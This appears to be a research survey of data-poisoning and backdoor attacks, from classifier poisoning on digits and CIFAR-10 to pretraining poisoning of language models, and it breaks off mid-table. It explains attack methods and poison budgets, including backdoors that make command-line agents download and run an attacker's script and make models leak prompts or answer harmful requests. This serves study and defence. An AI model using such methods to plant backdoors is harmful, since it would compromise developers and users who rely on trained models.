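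Success rates from different papers are difficult to compare even when the threshold is known. Nie and colleagues recorded a 50.2% success rate for an earlier method, FOA-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 16 levels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recorded 20% for the same method, model and limit, although their threshold was easier to pass. The teams used different surrogates and numbers of images, and either could account for some of the difference.

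Nie and colleagues ran two further tests that don't depend on a similarity score. In the first, they asked six commercial models questions about the original photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on altered ones. This test is closer to measuring misclassification, since any wrong answer counts, even though the attacker was aiming for a particular scene.

In the second, they asked models whether an image contained unsafe content such as violence. There were only two possible answers, so any error on an unsafe image meant labeling it safe. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, detection fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

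## How poisoning experiments on classifiers measure the cost of each goal

Most poisoning experiments use small datasets, partly because testing each batch of poison requires training a model. Their results depend heavily on the set-up.

### How a poisoner searches for good data

In the two-level problem of poisoning, the developer's training is the lower level and the attacker's choice of data is the upper level.

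A spam filter might give each email one score and put its boundary halfway between the average scores of genuine mail and spam. If the genuine examples score 1, 2 and 3 and the spam examples score 7, 8 and 9, the boundary is at 5. If the attacker then adds one email with a score of $x$ and the label "genuine", the average for genuine mail becomes $(6+x)/4$ and the boundary moves to $4+(6+x)/8$. When $x$ is 22, the boundary is at 7.5 and the filter lets through the spam that scores 7.

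In this example, every unit added to $x$ moves the boundary by 1/8, so the attacker can calculate the best $x$ without any trial training. (With 300 genuine examples instead of three, the boundary would move by only 1/602.) A larger model has no such simple formula. The attacker needs to know how the loss $L$ on clean validation data changes with the poisoned example $x_c$, and this depends on the trained parameters $w^*$:

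$$\frac{dL}{dx_c} = \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\top} \nabla_w L$$

The first factor is the effect of one training example on every trained parameter. For the spam filter's boundary, this effect was 1/8. The second factor is the effect of the parameters on the loss, which ordinary training software computes. The first factor takes more computation, and evasion doesn't need it because the parameters stay fixed.

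For simple models, the attacker can work out the first factor from the fact that training ends where the gradient is zero. The direct method inverts a matrix with one row and one column for each parameter. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues attacked a network with more than 450,000 parameters, for which the matrix would have over 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid storing the matrix, but they still require training the model almost exactly to its optimum at every step.

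Back-gradient optimisation, the method Muñoz-González and colleagues propose, stops training early, after 60 steps in their experiments on digits. It then runs those steps in reverse and adds up how each one depended on the poisoned example. Reversing the steps recovers the earlier parameters, so the attacker does not have to store them. The attacker then changes the poisoned example slightly and repeats the process, optimising one example at a time.

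### General errors and chosen errors

The attacker's goal appears only in the upper-level problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested two goals on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

In the error-generic attack, the attacker aimed to cause errors of any kind. The attacker added up to 60 poisoned digits, which started as copies of training images with randomly changed labels. The error rate almost doubled when poisoned digits made up less than 6% of the training data. Errors rose by similar amounts for most digits, though it was easier to cause errors on 5s. Random label flips did much less damage.

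In the error-specific attack, the attacker wanted the model to classify 8s as 3s. The validation set contained only 8s labeled as 3s, and the attacker looked for poison that would make the model predict those labels. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were classified as 3s.

The second attack used less poison but did less damage overall. Eights make up about a tenth of the digits, so a rise of 30 percentage points in their error rate adds only about 3 points to the error rate over all digits. The experiment also included only one pair of digits, 8 and 3, which look a lot alike, so another pair might need more poison.

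The validation set in this attack did not penalize errors on other digits, and errors on 3s rose slightly as a side effect. An attacker who wants to avoid this can add other digits, with their correct labels, to the validation set.

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class, and add a low risk of detection to the upper-level problem as a second objective. They argue that an attacker may prefer to poison more examples, each by less, because a developer who notices the poison can discard the whole training set. An attacker therefore may not choose the smallest poison budget that works.

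### Lowering accuracy in general

Some of the largest effects come from very small training sets. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained support vector machines on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. For 7 and 1, they copied a 7, labelled it 1 and changed its pixels step by step to increase the error on 500 validation images, updating the model after each step. In the runs shown for three pairs of digits, a single image altered this way raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures include the effect of the mislabelled copy, so the rise came from changing its pixels. By the end, the lower part of the 7 had straightened and looked more like a 1.

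A support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training examples close to it or on the wrong side of it. In a training set of 100 examples, a single well-placed example can move the boundary a long way. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated attacks of this kind on larger training sets and found that they became less effective as the sets grew, even though the share of poison stayed at 3%.

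Neural networks were even harder to damage. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of three digits, the error rate of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, rose only slightly. The same attack raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%.

Lu and colleagues then built TGDA, a stronger attack that trains a second network to produce poisoned images in large batches without changing any labels. In 2023, the same three researchers published Gradient Canceling, an even stronger attack, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data. CIFAR-10 is the set of small photographs used in the evasion experiments, and ResNet-18 is a standard image network.

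| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient Canceling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | Not tested | 5.54 | 13.73 |

Label flips barely affected the networks. TGDA had a larger effect, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. This more than doubled the network's error rate on clean images, from about 5% to 10.6%.

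Poisoning took much more computing time than evasion. The back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. TGDA took 75 hours on the same network and 162 hours on ResNet-18, with the work divided among eight graphics processors. The saliency-map evasion attack altered a digit in less than a second.

Gradient Canceling starts by damaging a trained network directly. The attacker overwrites the weights of a private copy until its accuracy is poor, then searches for training images that would make ordinary training settle on those bad weights. Training settles where the clean and poisoned data pull the weights in opposite directions with equal force:

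$$g(\text{clean}) + \varepsilon\, g(\text{poison}) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the training loss at the bad weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. With 3% poison, the average gradient over the poisoned images has to be about 33 times as large as the average over the clean ones.

Some models limit how hard an example can pull. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues prove that no poison of any design can produce the weights $w$ unless

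$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\langle w,\, g(\text{clean})\rangle}{0.28}$$

If the numerator is 0.028, for example, the attacker needs at least 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, the target was a damaged ResNet-18 that had lost 21.7 points of accuracy. A version of this formula gave an estimated threshold of 129% for that target, which is more poison than clean data. Adding 3% poison could not reproduce the target's weights, but it caused an accuracy loss almost two thirds as large as the target's.

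The Gradient Canceling attacks in the table could use pixel values outside the normal range, which an ordinary image file could not store. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned digits to the normal range, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 5.87 points instead of 9.55 for the convolutional network, and by 11.28 points instead of about 23 for logistic regression. Both drops still exceed the roughly 3 points that the malicious-noise bound allows against a good learner.

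Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.77 points to 1.66 at 0.8% poison. But dividing the data lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, so a developer who cared only about average accuracy would have done better without the defence.

### Spoiling a whole dataset

Poisoning is much easier for an attacker who can change every training image. Researchers call data altered this way "unlearnable." People usually make it for protection, adding faint noise to all the photographs they publish so that a model trained on them will perform badly on clean images.

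In the notation of the two-level problem, the lower level changes from training on clean and poisoned data together to training on poisoned data alone:

$$w^* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_p, w)$$

If an attacker alters every training image, no clean images remain for the model to learn the right patterns from. An attacker who only adds images leaves all the clean ones in place. Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 18.3 points, even when there was as much poisoned data as clean data.

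The budgets also measure different things. *Learning to Confuse* (2019), which adds noise of this kind, contrasts its aim of keeping the noise on each image as small as possible with the usual poisoner's aim of changing as few images as possible. An attack that adds invisible noise to nearly all the data uses little distortion but an extremely large poison budget. It is also a poor model of an outsider's attack because, as Lu and colleagues point out, changing the existing data would require breaking into the developer's database.

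### Changing the answer on one image

Two clean-label methods of instance-targeted poisoning have been especially influential, and both avoid solving the full two-level problem.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a particular stop sign, the target, as "speed limit". The attacker takes a photograph of a speed-limit sign and alters it slightly until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. A person still sees a speed-limit sign, so the label is correct. A model that learns to classify this image as "speed limit" may then classify the target the same way.

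Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching in *Witches' Brew* (2021). The attacker calculates how the weights would change if the model trained on the target image with the wrong label. The attacker then alters some of the training images, without changing their labels, until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. The model in effect learns the wrong label for the target, even though the target is not in its training set.

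*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) tested attacks like these on a common benchmark and found many of them fragile. For example, success rates fell sharply when the attacker had to prepare the poison on a surrogate model.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks from that benchmark in a setting that favours the attacker, who knows the training data, architecture and training procedure. The attacker alters 1% of the training images (500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10) by amounts a person would not notice. An attack succeeds only if the model gives the target the chosen wrong label, so the goal is source/target misclassification.

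The first experiment used gradient matching on 100 test images of planes, trying all nine wrong labels, with eight training runs for each combination of image and label. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few combinations were close to that average. The attack succeeded in every run for 58.7% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.4%.

### Predicting which images and labels are hard to poison

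Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict this difficulty without running an attack. Their first measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which is the share of predictions on the image that are correct over the whole course of clean training:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{training runs} \times \text{rounds per run}}$$

Researchers trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points for 40 rounds each, producing 4,000 predictions per image. An image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of those predictions that are correct. A high EPA means that the networks classified the image correctly from early in training and in nearly every run, so a small amount of poison is less likely to change the answer. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, and 90% of the time on another with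 an EPA of 0.6775.

The main experiment used the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. Running gradient matching on each image with nine labels and eight training runs per label gave 72,000 attacks. For planes, the success rate was 47.3% on high-EPA images and 93.8% on low-EPA images.

Some of that gap comes from images that the clean model already gets wrong. A third car had an EPA of 0.0275, meaning that clean networks misclassified it more than 97% of the time, so the 98.6% success rate against it is weak evidence of the poison's effect. Before comparing labels, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted.

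EPA is also much better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly selected plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was −0.511 for another attack, Bullseye Polytope. The dominant prediction score, a variant that counts how often the most common answer appears and so doesn't require the correct label, had correlations of −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for Bullseye Polytope.

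The remaining two measures take the attacker's chosen label into account. Poisoning distance, written $\delta$, is the smallest single step of training on the target with the wrong label that makes a clean model give that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}$$

Here $w_c$ are the clean weights, $g$ is the gradient and $y_p$ is the chosen label. The other measure, $\tau$, estimates how much poison the attacker needs by applying the threshold of Lu and colleagues to the model that this step produces. It is a lower bound only for that model, and another model that makes the same mistake might need less poison. Computing $\delta$ for all nine labels takes 1.3 seconds and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds, whereas a single attack with training from scratch could take up to 1 hour and 40 minutes.

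The table shows how much the label matters for five of the classes. Each figure is an average over the high-EPA and low-EPA images.

| True class | Success with the hardest label | Success with the easiest label |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% | 74% |
| Bird | 60% | 84% |
| Ship | 67% | 93% |
| Horse | 69% | 87% |
| Cat | 92% | 99% |

These results are the closest equivalent in poisoning to Carlini and Wagner's comparison of the nearest and farthest wrong class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label for a ship could pick the easiest one and succeed 93% of the time, while one who needed the hardest label would succeed 67% of the time with the same budget. The easiest label may differ from one ship to another, so the gap for individual images could be wider. $\delta$ and $\tau$ each put the hardest and easiest labels in the right order for eight of the ten classes.

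The choice of target image affected the success rate more than the amount of poison did. For ten high-EPA images, which are harder to attack, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For ten low-EPA images, a share of 0.1%, or 50 poisoned images, was enough for a success rate of 70%.

The trained model's confidence in the correct answer did not show how hard an image was to attack. Xu and colleagues compared high-EPA plane images with plane images of somewhat lower EPA that the trained network classified with over 98% confidence. Confidence averaged 99.85% for the high-EPA images and 99.99% for the lower-EPA images, but attacks succeeded on 47% of the high-EPA images and 91% of the lower-EPA ones, so a developer can't identify the vulnerable images by looking for low-confidence predictions.

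The pattern was stronger on another network, VGG-13, where gradient matching succeeded in 9% or 22% of attempts on high-EPA images, depending on the label, and in every attempt on low-EPA images. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With one label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA images and 25% of low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn stable predictions.

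The training method also affects how often poisoning succeeds. In transfer learning, the developer takes a network already trained on other data and trains only a new final layer, in this case on 2,500 images. With this method, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA ones, while Bullseye Polytope, a later attack, succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. StingRay, an earlier targeted attack, is more useful for comparing poisoning directly with evasion.

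### Backdoors

A backdoor attacker does not need to know in advance which image the model will see, but must put the trigger on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the method that later attacks followed, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training images, such as the stop signs with yellow squares, and changes their labels.

If the attacker cannot change labels, every marked image must already belong to the chosen class. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) tested this on handwritten digits by adding a faint brightness gradient to 30% of the 3s. The trained network classified unmarked digits almost perfectly but usually classified digits with the gradient as 3s. The attack's success fell rapidly when the attacker marked less than 20% of the 3s.

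The network can recognise a marked 3 from its shape alone, so it is unlikely to learn the mark unless many 3s carry it. When the label has been changed, the shape suggests the wrong label and only the mark helps predict the assigned one. The same paper gives a budget of 1–4% of samples for backdoors with changed labels. The clean-label budget is 30% of the samples of one digit out of ten, or about 3% of the whole training set. The two budgets are therefore similar if the 1–4% also refers to the whole set.

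Later attacks needed less poison. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the pretrained image network CLIP, using concepts such as "engine" and "headlight" as triggers instead of an added mark. Success rates stayed close to 100% as the share of poison fell from 1% to 0.1%, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 96%.

Xu and colleagues left backdoor attacks out of their study because the difficulty of such an attack depends mostly on the trigger and much less on the individual test image.

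### Poisoning aimed at confidence

Little research covers poisoning that lowers a model's confidence without changing its answers, and the topic is recent even for evasion. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes itself as the first dedicated study of attacks that alter confidence scores while leaving every predicted label unchanged. Its attacks make models underconfident, overconfident or erratic by changing inputs at the time of use.

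The closest case in poisoning is an attack in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021). A certifier accepts a model's answer only if it can guarantee that no small change to the input would change the answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to a fallback, such as a person. The attacker adds a trigger to a small number of training images and gives them random labels. With ten equally likely labels, the model can do no better on a triggered image than give each label a probability of 10%. That confidence is too low for the certifier, so it sends the image to the fallback. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make the attack very effective on triggered images, with little effect on others.

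However, random labels don't ensure that the original answer remains the most likely one, so this attack can also cause misclassification. If an attacker labelled 60% of the triggered stop signs correctly and spread the rest over other classes, the model should in principle still answer "stop", but with about 60% confidence. This would be confidence reduction in the strict sense, and it looks no harder than an ordinary backdoor.

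Poisoning can also target systems that return a set of possible answers instead of one. In conformal prediction, the developer uses separate calibration data to choose a threshold so that the returned set contains the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. A car's model might return only "stop" for a clear photograph of a road sign and both "stop" and "yield" for a blurred one. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers attackers who add classes to the set, which makes the system look less certain, or remove them, which makes it look more certain. Attackers can do either without changing the model's first choice.

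*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who alters the calibration set but not the model or its training data. Suppose the calibration set has 100 examples, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score that the model gives to a correct label. If the attacker alters the five lowest-scoring examples so that they score highly, the threshold rises to the original fifteenth-lowest score. The prediction sets then contain the correct answer only about 85% of the time, instead of about 90%. The paper studies such attacks in order to build defences against them.

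Attacks that fail at other goals also lower the model's confidence. In the transfer-learning experiment by Xu and colleagues, feature collision almost never changed the answer on high-EPA images, but it lowered confidence in the correct class by 4.8 percentage points on average. On low-EPA images, confidence fell by 19.8 points on average, and the attack succeeded 28.4% of the time. This suggests that a modest reduction in confidence takes less poison than a chosen error on the same image, though nobody in these experiments looked for the smallest budget that would produce it. A modest reduction in confidence is also easier than a chosen error in evasion.

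### Budgets for the different goals

| Goal | Source | Dataset and training | Poison budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in general | Biggio and colleagues | Two digits, support vector machine, 100 images | 1 added image | Error rises from 2–5% to 15–20% |
| Errors in general | Muñoz-González and colleagues | Ten digits, logistic regression, 1,000 images | Under 6% | Error almost doubles |
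| Errors in general | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 3% added | Accuracy falls by 5.5 points |
| Errors in general | Lu and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 3% added, pixel values unrestricted | Accuracy falls by 13.7 points |
| One class classified as another | Muñoz-González and colleagues | Ten digits, logistic regression, 1,000 images | Under 4% | Error on 8s rises from 20% to 50% |
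| Chosen answer on one image | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 from scratch | 1% altered | 79% success on planes |
| Chosen answer on one image | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, new final layer only | 1% altered | 1–95%, depending on attack and image |
| Chosen answer on any triggered image | *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* | CIFAR-10, pretrained CLIP network | 0.1% | Nearly 100% success |
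| Low confidence on triggered images | *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* | Road signs and digits | 1% | Certifier often rejects the answer |

The rows for ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 are the easiest to compare. Altering 1% of the images was usually enough to make the model give a chosen image of a plane a chosen wrong label, while a 3% share of poisoned images lowered overall accuracy by 5.5 or 13.7 points. If "any error" in the 2018 chart means error in general, these results reverse the chart's order for poisoning, as the theorems also suggested. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted attacker, who replaces clean images while the indiscriminate attacker only adds to them. Xu and colleagues consider replacement notably easier.

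The order changes again if attacks are compared by the number of poisoned images per wrong answer. Poisoning at most 1,500 images lowers accuracy by 5.54 points, which means 554 more errors on the 10,000 test images. The targeted attacker alters 500 images to change one answer. A backdoor can require fewer poisoned images per wrong answer than either, because 50 images let the attacker choose the answer on any number of inputs, but only if the attacker can get the trigger into each input.

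## How much poison models trained on web data need

Language models train on far more data than the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and much of it comes from the public web. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Poisoning 1% of that would take about 1.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

How many poisoned documents an attacker needs for a large dataset depends on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If it requires a fixed share, the attack becomes harder as the dataset grows. If it requires a fixed number, adding clean data gives no protection, and collecting more of the web gives the attacker more places to put the poison. An experiment with a single dataset can't distinguish the two cases, because any number of documents in it is also a share of it.

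Indiscriminate poisoning may require a larger share of poison as the training set grows, since the older attacks that Lu and colleagues tested became less effective on larger sets when the share stayed the same. Attacks aimed at one image or at inputs with a trigger behave differently.

### Models that match images with captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained their own versions of CLIP on 3 million captioned images from the web. In their targeted attack, the attacker picks one photograph and one wrong class, such as "basketball", and adds copies of the photograph with captions that mention basketball. With just three of these pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, the models assigned the photograph to the chosen class 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes.

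The backdoor took a hundred times as much poison. The attacker pasted a small patch on 300 different photographs and gave them captions for the chosen class. The attack then worked on 50% of new images with the patch. An attacker who wanted to control more than about 100 photographs would therefore need less poison for a backdoor, provided they could put the patch on each one.

The figure of three pairs depends on the generous assumption that the attacker can put the target photograph itself into the training data with a wrong caption, so the model only has to memorise it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attacker altered 500 images but kept their correct labels, and the target was not among them.

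Carlini and Terzis also varied the dataset's size. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million images as in one of 50,000, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor kept its strength in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million.

The targeted attack scaled less well. In a different dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time, half the rate of three pairs in the smaller dataset. This is weak evidence that larger datasets may require more poisoned pairs, because the two datasets differ in content as well as size.

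Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked in some training runs of a model with 5 million parameters, and worked in every run of a model with 30 million.

### Four objectives for a language model

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly web text. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller and more carefully checked collection to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An outsider who posts text on the web can poison only the pretraining data, so the poison has to keep working after post-training.

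Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested pre-training poisoning on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. They tried four attack goals, each on a separate set of models.

| Objective | What the attacker wants the model to do | Trigger | Result after post-training |
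|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Prompt extraction | Repeat its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaks more than a clean model under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product to another, or get a comparison of facts wrong | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
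| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |

The jailbreaking result in the table may make safety training look more effective than it was. The trigger did change the answers drastically, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

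The researchers looked for the smallest effective amount of poison only for the denial-of-service attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect still survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens. Despite its name, this attack is a backdoor rather than indiscriminate poisoning, because the poisoned models wrote as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

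### 250 documents

All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of poison samples from that of their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training larger models on more clean data, as developers usually do. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing.

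| Model size | Training data | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much data. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), for a total of 72. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

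Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. Roughly, a perplexity of 100 means that the average token had a probability of 1%. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had by then trained on far more clean text.

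One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result also held when the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half or twice the usual amount of data for their size. Another reason is probably that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they teach the model nothing that contradicts the poison. An indiscriminate attacker, who wants to make a model worse at ordinary inputs, lacks this advantage because their poison has to outweigh clean examples of the same kind, and a larger dataset contains more of those.

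The lethal dose conjecture, under which a larger dataset tolerates more poison, does not conflict with this result, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence and these models had no defence.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. It took more of them when many were put in the same training batch, perhaps because the model learns from repeated updates and each batch produces only one, however many poisoned examples it contains.

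A related test used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. About four batches, or 4,000 examples, produced a strong backdoor whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. The number needed was again nearly constant, but it was about 16 times the earlier figure of 250.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern there. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They fitted this formula to the success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

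$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

The developer's settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

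The order of the data also mattered. If all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, although clean data mixed in with the poison hardly weakened the backdoor. A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore does not guarantee the attacker a working backdoor if the model is later trained on clean data.

### What the 250-document result leaves open

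Souly and colleagues did not show that a pretraining backdoor would survive realistic post-training. The backdoor in their German-switching Pythia model almost disappeared when they trained the model to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples targeted the exact behaviour that the poison had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could choose them only by luck.

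The other main limit is the attack's objective, which was to make the model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on hidden compromises in AI agents, accepts that the result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible. But it notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison.

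### Making an agent run a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harder objective, which was to make an agent that works in the command line download and run an attacker's script whenever it met a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison.

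One of the two triggers compared was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's own request.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

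These rates are the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, which is a lenient measure. An agent that obeys on 5% of tries has about an 81% chance of obeying at least once in 32. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

With less poison, the attack became very weak. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, and 1.4% of the time when 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned. Hu and colleagues believe the smaller amount did better only because of noise, since they trained one model at each level. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

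Zhang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they also used 100 billion tokens and measured the effect after post-training. At 0.01% poison, the trigger for gibberish worked almost as well as at 0.1%, while the trigger for the command worked on fewer than one prompt in a hundred. The models and training recipes differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the objective strongly affects how much poison is needed. So does the trigger, since the file path worked about nine times as often as the rare string with the same command and the same amount of poison.

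### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Attacks were more successful on larger models in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tested. Their models all trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment shows that larger models are more vulnerable to the same poison. It doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as clean data grows.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the whole model. An adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a model with 1.5 billion, though each test with 20 or more poisoned examples was run only once.

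*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) placed poison in public discussions so that models would favour one name or product over another. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After pretraining, the poison's effect was about as strong in larger models, but post-training removed more of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

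Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for prompt extraction. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the attacker's goal and on what happens after pretraining. None of these experiments used a model near the size of today's largest, so they don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison one.

### The four goals in generated text

The four goals are defined for models that choose one answer from a fixed list, but a language model can phrase the same correct answer in thousands of ways. If any change in the output counted as misclassification, an attack that only changed "large" to "big" would succeed.

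Reducing a model's confidence also has a different effect on language models than on classifiers. A classifier whose confidence in "stop" falls from 90% to 60% still answers "stop" every time. A language model often picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same drop would raise its error rate by making it give a different answer in four cases out of ten instead of one.

| Objective | Nearest goal | Where the match fails |
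|---|---|---|
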